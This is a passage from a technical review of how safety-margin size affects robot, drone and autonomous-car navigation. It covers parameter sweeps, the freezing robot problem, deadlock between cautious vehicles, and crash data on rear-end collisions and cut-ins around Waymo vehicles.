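Each row covers the same 330 runs. The largest distances led to 4 fewer collisions, 6 fewer successes and 21 more stuck robots than the smallest. The changes in collisions and successes could be due to chance. The clearest effect is the steady rise in stuck robots. The results barely changed when Wang and colleagues repeated the test with five rarer kinds of object.

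Collisions probably stayed level because many of them had little to do with the margin. The robot starts each run without a list of hazards and learns which objects need extra room as it goes. Until it recognises an object, it keeps no extra distance from it, however large the margin.

The harm was greater when Wang and colleagues extended the largest clearance, 0.5 metres, to all 21 kinds of object in the simulation. Success fell from 12.7% to 9.1%, and the share of stuck robots rose from 44% to 57%, because the enlarged objects blocked narrow passages. Collisions fell only from 10.3% to 9.1%. All the margins tested seem to be above the size that gives the most arrivals, in the range where a larger margin reduces arrivals and prevents few collisions.

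Boldrer and colleagues found a plateau instead. Their drones don't communicate. Each computes a region of free space around itself and flies towards a point inside it. The margin is the smallest distance allowed between that point and the region's edge. They ran ten simulations per setting, in open air, with ten drones, each with a radius of 0.3 metres.

| Margin | Success rate | Mean smallest gap between centres | Mean travel time |
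|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 98% | 0.60 m | 60 s |
| 0.5 m | 100% | 0.89 m | 46 s |
| 1.0 m | 100% | 1.23 m | 47 s |

Two drones touch when their centres are 0.6 metres apart, so with no margin they had no room for error. The first half-metre of margin removed the failures, and the next half-metre added distance with almost no drawback. The drones with no margin were also the slowest. The researchers don't explain why, but drones that meet at very close range may need longer to get past each other. The 98% success rate means only two failures among 100 drones, and the test had no obstacles, which makes it the easiest case for a large margin.

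In the third sweep, from *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm by trial and error to reach for a goal behind two pillars that it could not sense. The arm received a reward for reaching the goal and a small penalty for touching a pillar. Hao added a penalty for coming within a set distance of a pillar, called the margin. This penalty rose from zero at the edge of the margin to its full value at the pillar's surface. Hao varied the width of the margin and the weight of the added penalty, training ten copies of the arm for each combination.

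The pillars had a radius of 30 millimetres during training. Hao also tested the trained arms on pillars with a radius of 55 millimetres. A collision did not end a run, so the success rate counts only runs that reached the goal without touching a pillar.

| Margin width | Penalty weight | Closest distance kept in training layout | Success, 30 mm pillars | Success, 55 mm pillars | Collisions, 55 mm pillars |
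|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mm | 1.5 | 25 mm | 91.6% | 53.2% | 42.2% |
| 60 mm | 1.5 | 37 mm | 93.2% | 81.8% | 12.6% |
| 80 mm | 1.5 | 47 mm | 95.2% | 89.8% | 5.8% |
| 100 mm | 1.5 | 57 mm | 92.0% | 84.2% | 9.2% |
| 80 mm | 0.75 | 25 mm | 91.0% | 51.8% | 42.8% |
| 80 mm | 3.0 | 68 mm | 55.6% | 54.4% | 1.4% |

The arm did about equally well at every margin width with the pillars it had trained on. The width mattered only when the pillars were larger than expected. In that case 80 millimetres did best, but the differences from 60 and 100 millimetres were small enough to be chance. A margin can therefore seem almost irrelevant if it is tested only under the conditions the controller was built for.

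A 40-millimetre margin with the normal weight and an 80-millimetre margin with half that weight both resulted in the robot keeping a distance of 25 millimetres, and their results were nearly identical. For a soft penalty, the distance the robot actually keeps is therefore a better guide to the results than the margin in the formula.

Doubling the weight almost eliminated collisions, but it also stopped 3 of the 10 arms from learning to reach the goal, and these arrived in at most 8% of runs. Since the average across all ten was 55.6%, the other seven arrived in about 76% to 79% of runs, which is also worse than with the normal weight. Every direct line from the starting position to a goal crosses at least one pillar, so under a strong penalty the arm probably learned early in training that staying away from the pillars scored better than trying to get past them.

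This problem also occurred at the normal weight when Hao repeated the training with two other learning algorithms. With each, 2 of 20 arms failed to learn to reach the goal reliably. With pillars of the training size, the penalty for closeness lowered the success rate from 99% to 86% under one algorithm and from 100% to 89% under the other. These failures differ from those of a vehicle that gets stuck on its way, because the margin acted during training and reducing it afterwards would not repair the controller.

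### Sweeps on cars

Researchers testing cars have mostly varied something other than distance. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026) comes close to a full sweep. It models pairs of drivers whose routes cross or merge, with each driver choosing the best response to the other. It builds 93 encounters from 12 recorded pairs. In each encounter, the two cars would reach the point where their routes meet within two seconds of each other.

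Raising the drivers' weight on avoiding a collision from 100 to 1,000 cut the share of encounters with a collision from 43% to 12%. The cars also kept larger gaps and braked more gently, because they adjusted earlier. None of the encounters ended in deadlock, whereas merely doubling a weight did serious damage with the arm. But this penalty acts only when the cars are close to contact, and both drivers responded to each other, which a real car can't count on.

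*CorrectionPlanner* (2026) tests different warning thresholds. Its planner estimates the chance that a planned movement will lead to a collision and revises the plan if the estimate exceeds the threshold. On Waymo driving data, stricter checking led to fewer collisions and slightly less progress. At a threshold of 0.8, the planner missed about 70% of upcoming collisions and warned of the rest only about one second ahead. At lower thresholds, the warnings came two to four times earlier. Allowing more revisions did not improve results further, partly because the planner could get stuck among unsafe plans.

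A third test shows that a stricter safety check more often leaves a car with no acceptable path. In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) check several candidate paths for a simulated car and discard any that come too close to where other road users are likely to be. When they required clearance only from each road user's most likely movement, no candidate survived in 11.2% of driving situations. When they required clearance from every movement with a probability of at least 10%, the figure rose to 22.6%. When no candidate survives, the car has to fall back on following the centre line of its route. Hu and colleagues kept the looser rule. They ran the check on recorded situations, so they did not measure how many collisions the stricter rule would have prevented.

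*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests a learned controller for left turns at a junction, both with and without a module that corrects risky commands.

| Controller | Collisions | Success rate | Neither | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 20.4% | 79.2% | 0.4% | 12.3 m/s |
| With risk correction | 13.2% | 84.2% | 2.6% | 11.0 m/s |

The correction slowed the car and left a few more runs unfinished, but it prevented more than three collisions for every unfinished run it added. The success rate therefore rose, as MA-DV2F's did before its peak. The figures average three training runs that differed considerably, so the size of the gain is uncertain. With only two settings, the comparison can't show where further correction would begin to reduce the success rate.

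### Which shapes recur

In nearly all the sweeps that start from a small margin, the first increase prevents many collisions and later increases prevent fewer. For MA-DV2F on an open field with 50 vehicles, the first 0.75 metres cut the failure rate from 27.6% to 0.2%. For the arm with large pillars, widening the margin from 40 to 60 millimetres prevented 30 collisions per 100 runs, and widening it to 80 prevented another 7. Collisions don't always fall steadily. In the roundabout test by Beklaryan and colleagues, they sometimes rose slightly with the margin while it was still small.

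The margin needed to reach the flat part depends on the errors it has to absorb. *Low-Latency Mapless ESDF Queries for MAV Reactive Collision Avoidance* (2026) tests small drones in simulated forests, using a margin that grows with the drone's uncertainty about its own position. When the position error was below about 2 centimetres, the margin made almost no difference to safety. At 4 centimetres, it cut collisions among fine branches from 38.2% to 21.1%. Between bare trunks, where there were few thin obstacles to hit, it helped only when the error was above 6 centimetres.

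The loss of arrivals is less consistent. It was steep for MA-DV2F among obstacles, gradual for the indoor robot and absent for the drones in open air. The success rate therefore peaks only when the sweep is wide enough to include both collisions and failures to arrive, and the surroundings are tight enough to cause failures to arrive. A flat result is weak evidence about margins larger than those tested or about tighter surroundings, such as narrow streets.

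Travel time shows no common pattern. The drones flew faster with a margin than without one, but the arm's path grew from 0.52 to 0.60 metres as its margin widened from 40 to 100 millimetres.

Some controllers hardly respond to their settings. Hao also tested a classical potential field that could sense the pillars, and varied the strength of its push from 0.01 to 100. The arm never collided, and its success rate stayed between 88% and 90%. The push grows so steeply near a surface that even a weak setting stops the arm before contact. The pillars did not cause the missed goals, because the arm missed just as many with the push switched off, so tuning the push would not have recovered them.

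## Why does an overcautious vehicle get stuck?

A car 2.0 metres wide can drive through a 3.5-metre gap only if its safety margin is at most 0.75 metres on each side. If the margin is even slightly larger, the car stops or takes another route. Across thousands of simulated vehicles, average arrivals decline smoothly as the margin grows, because the vehicles meet gaps of many widths and each increase makes a few more of them too narrow.

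A car can complete its route only if it can pass through the narrowest gap. If a street has nine gaps of 4.5 metres and one of 3.5, a 2-metre-wide car that keeps a margin of 0.8 metres on each side can pass through nine of them but can't complete the route. Sensor errors matter most when a gap is close to the width the car needs. With a margin of 0.7 metres, the car needs 3.4 metres and could use the 3.5-metre gap, but it will treat the gap as too narrow if it underestimates the width by 15 centimetres. If the estimate fluctuates from one sensor frame to the next, the car may start and stop repeatedly.

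These figures assume the safety margin is a hard limit. With a soft penalty for closeness, the car can pass through with 0.6 metres on each side whenever that penalty is smaller than the penalty for waiting.

### Waiting for a long enough gap

At a junction, the car needs a gap in time. Suppose vehicles pass at random at an average rate of q per second, and a waiting car crosses only if no vehicle will arrive for τ seconds (the Greek letter tau). Its mean wait is

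W = (e^(qτ) − qτ − 1)/q

In random traffic, a fraction e^(−qτ) of gaps are longer than τ, so the car lets an average of e^(qτ) − 1 shorter gaps pass before a suitable one comes. Multiplying this number by the average length of the shorter gaps, 1/q − τ/(e^(qτ) − 1) seconds, gives the average wait W.

| Gap required | Mean wait at 450 vehicles per hour | At 900 per hour | At 1,350 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
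| 6 s | 3 s | 8 s | 17 s |
| 8 s | 6 s | 18 s | 43 s |
| 10 s | 10 s | 35 s | 101 s |

Raising the required gap from 6 to 10 seconds adds 7 seconds to the wait on the quiet road and 84 seconds on the busy one. A cautious setting that seems harmless in light traffic can therefore fail in heavy traffic. With a 10-second gap on the busy road, about one wait in six would exceed 180 seconds, the point at which CARLA ends a run for inactivity.

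Real traffic isn't random, because upstream traffic lights bunch vehicles together. This leaves longer gaps between the bunches, which shortens the wait. Drivers also slow down to let a waiting car in, which the formula and many planners don't account for.

### The freezing robot problem

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, studied mobile robots that have to cross a crowd. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary evasive manoeuvres. They call this the freezing robot problem.

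The most obvious explanation is that, in the vehicle's forecast, the regions people might occupy grow until no path remains between them. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this the uncertainty explosion. Some planners therefore kept the uncertainty of each forecast as small as the sensor noise, because the robot would soon replan anyway. This works in sparse crowds.

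Trautman and Krause argue that better forecasts of individuals do not solve the problem. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, gives the full reasoning. The planner looks for the path with the lowest expected cost, which is the path's length plus penalties for collisions, averaged over everything the people might do. Even if the planner knew exactly where each person would walk, the robot would still have to fit its path between theirs. As more people enter the same room, their paths fill the floor, and the cost of the best remaining path rises without limit. Uncertainty can only make this worse, because the planner must then allow for each person being in more places. Better forecasts can raise the crowd density at which the robot freezes, but it will still freeze at some higher density.

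Suppose four people walk side by side down a corridor towards a robot. An exact forecast of their present courses leaves the robot no way through, so it has to stop or turn back. In practice two of them would probably step aside, as they would for another person. Trautman and Krause call this joint collision avoidance, and their argument depends on it. The "perfect" forecast in their proof is exact only for paths that don't depend on the robot. A forecast that includes people's reactions has to depend on what the robot does, so it can't treat each person separately.

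Their alternative, interacting Gaussian processes, forecasts the robot and the people together. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole paths. The software draws a possible path for each person and for the robot, then weights the combination by how far apart the paths stay. For each pair at each moment, the weight includes the factor

1 − α × exp(−d²/2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two paths, and α, between 0.9 and 0.99, sets the strength of the effect. The distance h, which acts as a margin, is the closest that pedestrians usually come to one another. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the paths touch, 0.40 at a distance of h and 0.87 at 2h. The robot takes the first step of its own path in the most probable combination of paths and repeats the calculation about ten times a second. Because the factor applies to every pair, the people's forecast paths also bend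 to stay apart.

In the joint model, the robot and the people make room for each other. If someone keeps walking straight at the robot, the observations soon outweigh the assumption that the person will cooperate, and the robot goes around. Trautman considered a simpler model, in which everyone gives way to the robot, but rejected it because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous.

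### Tests in real crowds

Trautman first tested the idea on video of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich. In each of ten runs, the planners received the start and goal of a real pedestrian who had crossed a crowd. The cooperative planner's paths averaged 370 pixels in the image, compared with 378 for the pedestrians and 403 for a planner that didn't model cooperation. The longer paths weren't reliably safer. In one run the noncooperative planner came within 8 pixels of someone, less than the width of a person's shoulders, which was about 13 pixels.

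The people in the video could not react to the planners, and they had already made room for the real pedestrian, so a planner that predicted an opening there was likely to find one. The test supports using the model to predict where openings appear, but it can't show that people would make the same room for a robot.

Trautman sent a robot across a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime. It had to travel 6 metres at no more than 0.3 metres per second, through crowds of up to about one person per square metre. Trautman walked within a few metres of the robot and pressed the emergency stop if it came within a metre of a person or wall and neither side seemed to be avoiding the collision. The runs he stopped are counted as unsafe in the table.

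| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed forecasts of individuals, no cooperation | 126 | 63% |
| Simpler forecasts, with cooperation | 89 | 28% |
| Detailed forecasts, with cooperation | 108 | 19% |

The second planner predicted individuals less accurately than the first, but its rate of unsafe runs was less than half as high. This is the most direct evidence that modelling cooperation matters more than predicting each person accurately.

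When the noncooperative planner failed, it typically found no path through the people and crept along the walls instead of stopping. The robot's steering was too imprecise to avoid contact there, so too much caution about people made it more likely to hit something.

The comparison overstates the benefit somewhat, because the noncooperative planner happened to face denser crowds. Based on its counts at each density, the best planner would have had an unsafe rate of about 32% instead of 19% if it had faced the same mix of densities, which is still half the noncooperative planner's rate. Trautman had also designed the cooperative planners, and he decided when to press the button. Cooperation did not remove the limit either, since all three planners consistently failed above 0.8 people per square metre.

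A fourth planner did freeze. It drove in a straight line, and every tenth of a second it chose the fastest of several speeds, from zero to 0.3 metres per second, whose estimated collision probability was at most 0.3. In dense crowds it almost never moved and waited for the crowd to thin out, so it completed no run at an average density above 0.55 people per square metre. People driving the same robot by remote control got through at higher densities without an emergency stop.

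The stationary robot also gave people no cue to respond to. Trautman notes that they could not tell whether it was switched off or waiting for them. With the cooperative planner, the robot kept turning on the spot while its way was blocked, which made it easier to understand. One diner noticed this and kept stepping in front of the robot as it turned.

Later researchers accepted much of this explanation but questioned the proposed solution. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) argues that hand-written interaction formulas do not generalise to complex crowds. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) points out that joint avoidance should work among people who are moving, but that other situations call for more complex social behaviour. A group chatting in a doorway, for instance, has no reason to adjust its path. The paper describes an earlier robot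 that cleared its way by moving, speaking, drawing in its arm or touching people lightly. In tests, this robot solved freezing problems and people's impressions of it improved.

### When every vehicle defers

Two careful vehicles can also block each other. *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard, 2026) distinguishes this deadlock from livelock, in which vehicles keep adjusting their movements without making progress.

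A vehicle can get stuck when it first predicts what its neighbours will do and then chooses its own action. Suppose two cars reach opposite ends of a narrow bridge. If each predicts that the other will go first, both wait, and both predictions are wrong. Neither car can fix this by predicting more carefully, because the other car's response depends on its own action, which it has not yet chosen. Planning for the worst that every neighbour might do makes the problem worse, because the vehicle may then find no safe movement.

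In *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, Morales and Ferreri (2026) measured the effect in a simulation. Two powered chairs had to travel side by side along an office corridor so that their passengers could talk. Each chair's software could detect the other chair's position and speed but not its planned movements. The software listed possible movements for both chairs, scored every pair, selected one and carried out its own chair's movement from that pair.

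In the standard version, both chairs chose the pair with the best combined score, so they always agreed. Morales and Ferreri compared this with other rules on four layouts of traffic cones, with 12 runs in each direction. Under a rule that planned for the partner's worst available action, anticlockwise stalls rose from one to five in 12 runs (0.08 to 0.42 per run). Clockwise stalls must have fallen, because the average rise over both directions was only 0.08 per run, with a standard error of 0.16. The chairs also covered slightly less of the route. The overall rise in stalls could be due to chance, so the experiment gives only weak support to the idea that pessimism about a partner causes stalls.

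Under a different rule, each chair planned as if its partner would take a contested gap, so both gave way. Clockwise stalls rose from none to five in 12 runs, across three of the four layouts. The chairs touched the cones less deeply under this rule, but Morales and Ferreri don't count that as a safety gain, because a stopped vehicle can't hit a cone.

Ignoring the partner did not work either. Morales and Ferreri compared each rule's choices with recordings of people driving the chairs, and measured how far the chosen movement ended from the driver's actual position three seconds later. The average distance was 1.65 metres for the standard rule, 2.01 metres for a random choice among feasible movements and 2.30 metres for a rule that ignored the partner.

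### When standing still is the cheapest plan

A vehicle can also get stuck with a clear road ahead. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) describes a failure called paralysis, in which a planner keeps evaluating its options without carrying out any of them. This can occur when two routes are almost equally good and committing to either carries a small penalty. Each time the planner recalculates, waiting one more step scores slightly better than committing. Oversized collision margins can have the same effect by ruling out every first move.

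Suppose a planner looks two steps ahead, with a penalty of 0.3 for pulling away from rest and a reward of 0.1 for each step of progress. Setting off scores 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 and standing still scores 0, so the vehicle stands still. The comparison is the same at the next step, and the vehicle never moves. If the planner looked four steps ahead, setting off would score 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and the vehicle would go.

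Morales and Ferreri included a reward for progress because standing still could satisfy every other term in their cost. They fitted the costs to human driving, but the drivers were almost always moving at cruising speed, and a planner fitted only to those moments would have learned no cost for standing still. They therefore took a quarter of the fitting data from moments when the chairs were moving slowly.

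Howard proposes two remedies. The vehicle can commit to a choice for a short time, and it can switch plans only if the new one is better by a set amount. The second remedy also prevents a form of livelock in which a robot hesitates between two corridors because their costs differ by only about 1% and tiny changes in the estimates keep reversing their order. Howard's examples use a simple grid world, so they show how these failures arise but not how often they affect real vehicles.

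### Turn-taking, zones to avoid and symmetry breaking

Traffic rules prevent many deadlocks by assigning turns. At an all-way stop in the United States, the driver who arrives first normally goes first, and if two arrive together, the one on the left yields to the one on the right. But if four cars arrive at the same moment, each has another on its right and all four must wait, so a turn-taking rule also needs a way to settle ties.

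Where a vehicle waits also matters. In Morales and Ferreri's study, the chair in front stops if its partner falls more than 3 metres behind, but only when no obstacle is within 2.5 metres, so that it doesn't block a gap the partner still has to use. A car can follow the same principle at a junction by entering only when it has room to leave on the far side.

Some planners steer a robot away from places where it is likely to freeze. The survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* describes one that penalizes paths for the risk of entering a dense crowd, so the robot may take a longer route around it. Another accepts more risk for moments further ahead, where forecasts are uncertain, so that this uncertainty doesn't block a path that may well be clear by the time the robot arrives.

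Symmetry breaking makes identical vehicles behave differently. One way to break symmetry is a shared convention, such as MA-DV2F's rule that every vehicle passes obstacles on the same side. Sinhmar and colleagues instead amplify small differences in timing, with a controller that keeps each vehicle on its planned path and changes only its speed.

Suppose two robots approach a crossing at right angles, both at 2 metres per second, and must stay 2 metres apart. The contested stretch of each path runs from 2 metres before the crossing point to 2 metres after it. A robot 10 metres from the crossing point will occupy its stretch from 4 to 6 seconds from now, and one 10.2 metres away will occupy its stretch from 4.1 to 6.1 seconds from now. These periods overlap, so the robots are in conflict.

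The robot that would arrive first speeds up slightly, and the other slows down slightly. This widens the difference in arrival times, which strengthens both responses, until the two periods no longer overlap. If both robots would arrive at exactly the same time, there is no difference to make either one speed up or slow down. But the controller makes this state unstable when the conflict is serious, so even a tiny variation in timing or measurement determines which robot goes first. Once the conflict has passed, both return to their normal speeds.

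A larger required distance makes the conflict harder to resolve. At 1 metre, each robot would occupy its contested stretch for 1 second instead of 2, so their arrival times would need to differ by only half as much. At 4 metres, they would need to differ by 4 seconds, and the robots would have to notice each other earlier to create that gap.

Sinhmar and colleagues prove that their method avoids collisions and deadlocks, but only if every vehicle uses it and can sense the others from far enough away. The proof also excludes head-on meetings, which the vehicles can't resolve by changing speed alone. A car among human drivers can't rely on the guarantee because the drivers don't use the method, although they may respond to its small changes of speed. The researchers based the method partly on studies of pedestrians, who usually slow a little or speed up into an opening and rarely need to stop.

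A vehicle that gets stuck despite precautions needs a way to recover. Morales and Ferreri's chairs reverse along the path they have just driven if they can't move for half a second, and reverse twice as far if they get stuck again in the same place. In the 24 runs on the recorded route, with and without cones, the chairs resumed every time. Two of the 24 runs on new cone layouts ended with one chair waiting while its partner was still reversing out of a blocked corner.

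Small tests like these can't establish how rare such failures are. After a series of repairs, Morales and Ferreri saw no stalls in 12 runs, down from a rate of 28% before, but that result is still consistent with a true rate of nearly 25%. They estimate that distinguishing a stall rate of 10% from one of 5% would take about 74 runs of each version.

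## How do large margins affect the people and traffic around the vehicle?

When a vehicle stops, brakes early or leaves a long gap, the people around it may walk into it, hit it from behind or move into the space it leaves. Whether extra caution prevents collisions therefore depends partly on how they respond.

### When stopping leads to more collisions

Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2027), in *TASC*, trained a simulated service robot by trial and error to cross a walled room 10 metres square among walking people. The robot drives at up to 1 metre per second, cannot reverse and has 20 seconds to reach a goal 3 to 7 metres away. Each episode ends at the first contact. The study's November 2026 preprint reports 10,000 episodes for each crowd size.

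Without retraining the robot, the researchers then added a rule that set its forward speed to zero whenever its time to collision (TTC) with any pedestrian fell below a threshold.

| Robot stops when TTC is below | Collisions with people, 5 pedestrians | Collisions with people, 10 pedestrians | Timeouts, 10 pedestrians | Success rate, 10 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4.5% | 17.4% | 0.4% | 78.8% |
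| 0.5 s | 3.8% | 16.4% | 0.5% | 79.8% |
| 1.0 s | 4.1% | 19.8% | 0.9% | 76.0% |
| 1.5 s | 5.2% | 25.2% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| 2.0 s | 5.7% | 30.9% | 14.0% | 52.9% |

The mildest rule prevented a few collisions with almost no downside. The strictest rule raised the collision rate among ten pedestrians by more than three quarters and made the robot time out far more often. In most of the sweeps in earlier sections, by contrast, a larger margin reduced collisions but made the vehicle fail to arrive more often.

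This is because the simulated pedestrians walked into the stopped robot. Someone walking towards it at 1 metre per second triggers the 2-second rule from 2 metres away. With ten people in a small room, somebody is often that close and approaching, so the robot stands still in their way. The robot also stops for people who would have walked past, because the researchers computed time to collision (TTC) as the gap divided by the closing speed, which ignores whether the paths meet.

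Even without the stopping rule, pedestrians often walked into the robot. With ten pedestrians present, the one involved was approaching faster than the robot in 78% of collisions, and the robot was moving at less than 0.2 metres per second in 38%. The robot was within the pedestrian's field of view in 94% of them.

These results depend heavily on the behaviour of the simulated pedestrians, who steer around the robot but never slow down for it, and who respond only when it is within 2 metres and inside a 200-degree arc in front of them. Most real people would step around a stationary robot or wait. Malmir and colleagues write that among real people a temporary stop is the safer failure. They attribute the robot's low timeout rate partly to its training, which penalised a timeout as heavily as a collision. The experiment therefore shows that stopping protects a vehicle only if others can and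 will avoid it, not that robots in shopping centres should stop less.

Avoiding people can also make a robot hit other things more often. Malmir and colleagues trained a second robot only in crowds of seven. Among five pedestrians, it hit people in 3.5% of episodes, compared with 4.5% for the first robot, but it hit walls in 6.0%, compared with 1.9%. The researchers trained the second robot only once, so the difference may be partly due to chance. Trautman's dining-hall robot similarly crept along the walls to avoid people.

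### Braking and the driver behind

The driver directly behind a stopped vehicle is the person on the road least able to avoid it. An autonomous car controls only the gap in front of it. The driver behind controls the rear gap, which shrinks each time the car brakes.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, and the driver behind takes one second to react, then brakes at 6 m/s² until the speeds match.

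| What the car in front does | How much the gap shrinks |
|---|---|
| Brakes at 3 m/s² to a stop | 3 m |
| Brakes at 6 m/s² for one second, then holds its speed | 6 m |
| Brakes at 6 m/s² to a stop | 20 m |
| Brakes at 8 m/s² to a stop | 28 m |

A driver following one second behind has a gap of 20 metres. That gap is more than enough in the first two cases, but it is used up entirely in the third and is too short to prevent a crash in the fourth. The UDV recordings showed that even shorter gaps are common on German motorways.

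A larger margin therefore affects the driver behind in two opposite ways. A car that responds to a hazard from further away can brake at 3 m/s² instead of 6, which uses up 3 metres of the gap to the driver behind instead of 20. But a larger margin also makes the car treat more things as hazards. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb or a lorry near the edge of the next lane may fall inside the enlarged outline, and the car brakes even though nothing would have happened. This false braking is especially hard on the driver behind, who sees no reason for it and so can't anticipate it.

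How abruptly the controller responds matters as much as the size of its margin. A planner such as PDM-Lite sets its target speed to zero as soon as two forecast outlines overlap, so slightly enlarging an outline can make the vehicle stop. A controller that treats the margin as a soft penalty can respond to the same overlap by easing off the throttle.

Simulators can overstate the risk of rear-end collisions when the surrounding traffic does not react to the autonomous vehicle. *AETHER* (2026) tests four neural-network planners in reconstructed street scenes, running each scene once with surrounding vehicles that replay their recorded movements and once with vehicles that react to the autonomous vehicle. With replayed traffic, the planners had 200 collisions with other vehicles for which they were not at fault, and 98% of these were rear-end collisions. Reactive traffic reduced not-at-fault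 collisions by 28 per 100 paired runs. At-fault collisions rose by 4 per 100, which could be due to chance.

Hard braking by the ego vehicle caused few of the rear-end collisions. It had braked harder than 4 m/s² in the two seconds before only 6% of them, and it was stationary in 10%. A replayed vehicle keeps its recorded speed whatever is in front of it, so it will hit an ego vehicle that is driving more slowly than the recorded car did. Tests with replayed traffic therefore exaggerate the danger of driving slowly, while tests with reactive traffic may understate it if every simulated driver is attentive.

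### How often other drivers hit automated vehicles from behind

Concern about rear-end crashes goes back to the first public tests. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites an analysis of Californian crash reports from 2014 to 2017. In most of them, another vehicle had rear-ended the automated vehicle, usually when the automated vehicle was stopped or nearly stopped.

This pattern alone is weak evidence about caution. Suppose that over the same distance, a human driver hits ten cars from behind and is hit from behind ten times, while an automated vehicle hits one car and is hit ten times. The automated vehicle is struck in 91% of its rear-end crashes, and the human driver in 50%. Other drivers hit both equally often, so the automated vehicle's share is higher only because it hits fewer cars.

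Answering the question requires crash rates per mile, which Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) calculated in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They used crash reports that US companies must file with the federal government. Companies report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read each description and kept the crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. They compared the crash rate of Waymo's robotaxis, which drove about 50 million miles without a driver up to the end of 2024, with the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers in the same urban areas and years. The table covers rear-end crashes between two vehicles.

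| Rear-end crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle hit the one ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another vehicle hit it from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |

If other drivers had run into Waymo's cars as often as they run into human drivers, they would have done so about 22 times, but they did so 13 times. The interval just includes equal rates, so we can't conclude from these data that Waymo's cars get hit less often than human drivers. If the cars' caution regularly surprised other drivers, we would expect Waymo's cars to be hit much more often than human drivers, and the data make that unlikely.

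Teoh and colleagues left freeways out of the comparison because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the period, but freeways are where short gaps at high speed are most dangerous. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, so Waymo's cars may have driven more on slow streets, where following drivers have more time to stop. The margin was also never varied, so the low rate might come from smooth braking, the choice of streets or the margin itself. The comparison therefore can't show whether a Waymo with a smaller margin would be hit more or less often.

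Jang uses a measure that doesn't require mileage, so the study can include every US operator. Among rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, it divides the number in which the automated vehicle hit another by the number in which another vehicle hit it. The ratio was 0.121, or about one crash of the first kind for every eight of the second. For human drivers the ratio is 1 by definition, since each crash involves one driver who hits and one who is hit. Without the largest operator, the ratio was 0.143, with an interval from 0 to 0.45.

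This method assumes that the number of times other drivers hit automated vehicles is roughly proportional to the distance those vehicles drive. If an automated vehicle ran into two others and its abrupt braking caused it to be hit 20 times instead of 10, the ratio of times it hit others to times it was hit would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, and abrupt braking would make it look safer. Jang looked for signs of this and found that automated vehicles were stationary in 52% of the crashes in which they were hit from behind, compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles. But a car hit while braking hard is still moving, so a low share of stationary cars can't rule out abrupt braking. The mileage-based rates are better evidence, although they cover only one company.

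In other types of crash, automated vehicles were stationary far more often than human-driven ones. They were stationary in 65% of sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, against 6% for human-driven vehicles, and in 20% of crashes between vehicles going straight on crossing roads, against 0.4%. Some may have stopped where other drivers did not expect it, as the robot did among its simulated pedestrians, and others may have stopped because a crash was coming, which is the right response if the crash can't be avoided. The figures don't show how many stopped for each reason.

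Stopping seems to make the outcome milder. Of the reported incidents in which an automated vehicle from any company was stopped, Teoh and colleagues judged 14% serious enough that someone might have called the police. The share was 43% when the vehicle was travelling at 11 to 44 miles per hour. These figures cover only incidents that happened, so they don't show how many incidents stopping caused or prevented.

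### Cut-ins

A long gap in front of a car also gives other drivers room to cut in. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched 25,906 recorded scenes from Waymo's public driving data for human drivers changing lanes into the space ahead of another vehicle. They found 706 such cut-ins ahead of a Waymo and 3,172 ahead of human-driven cars.

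Drivers usually left less room when cutting in ahead of the Waymo than ahead of a human driver. The median gap between the entering car and the vehicle behind it was 7.58 metres for the Waymo and 9.57 metres for human drivers. Speed doesn't explain the whole difference, since the medians were 7.51 and 9.25 metres among vehicles travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. Gaps under 10 metres made up 68% of cut-ins ahead of the Waymo and 52% of those ahead of human drivers, but gaps under 5 metres were rarer ahead of the Waymo, at 9% against 14%.

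Most of these cut-ins were not close to a crash. In 91% of cut-ins ahead of the Waymo, the entering car was moving at least as fast as the Waymo, so the gap was not shrinking when the car crossed the lane line. The Waymo typically slowed by 2.4 km/h over the next two seconds, compared with 1.4 km/h for human drivers.

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may deliberately take advantage of a car they know will give way, or they may have learned that it brakes reliably and so feel safe with less room. The researchers cite a game-theoretic argument that if a vehicle always yields, everyone else does best by taking the gap. They also cite field studies in which people followed automated vehicles more closely than human-driven ones. If that holds generally, the margin behind a cautious car shrinks for the same reason as the margin in front.

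The counts don't show whether people cut in front of a Waymo more often than a human-driven car. Each scene contains one Waymo and often several human-driven cars, so people had more chances to cut in front of a human-driven car. Comparing the rates would require cut-ins per mile for each kind of vehicle.

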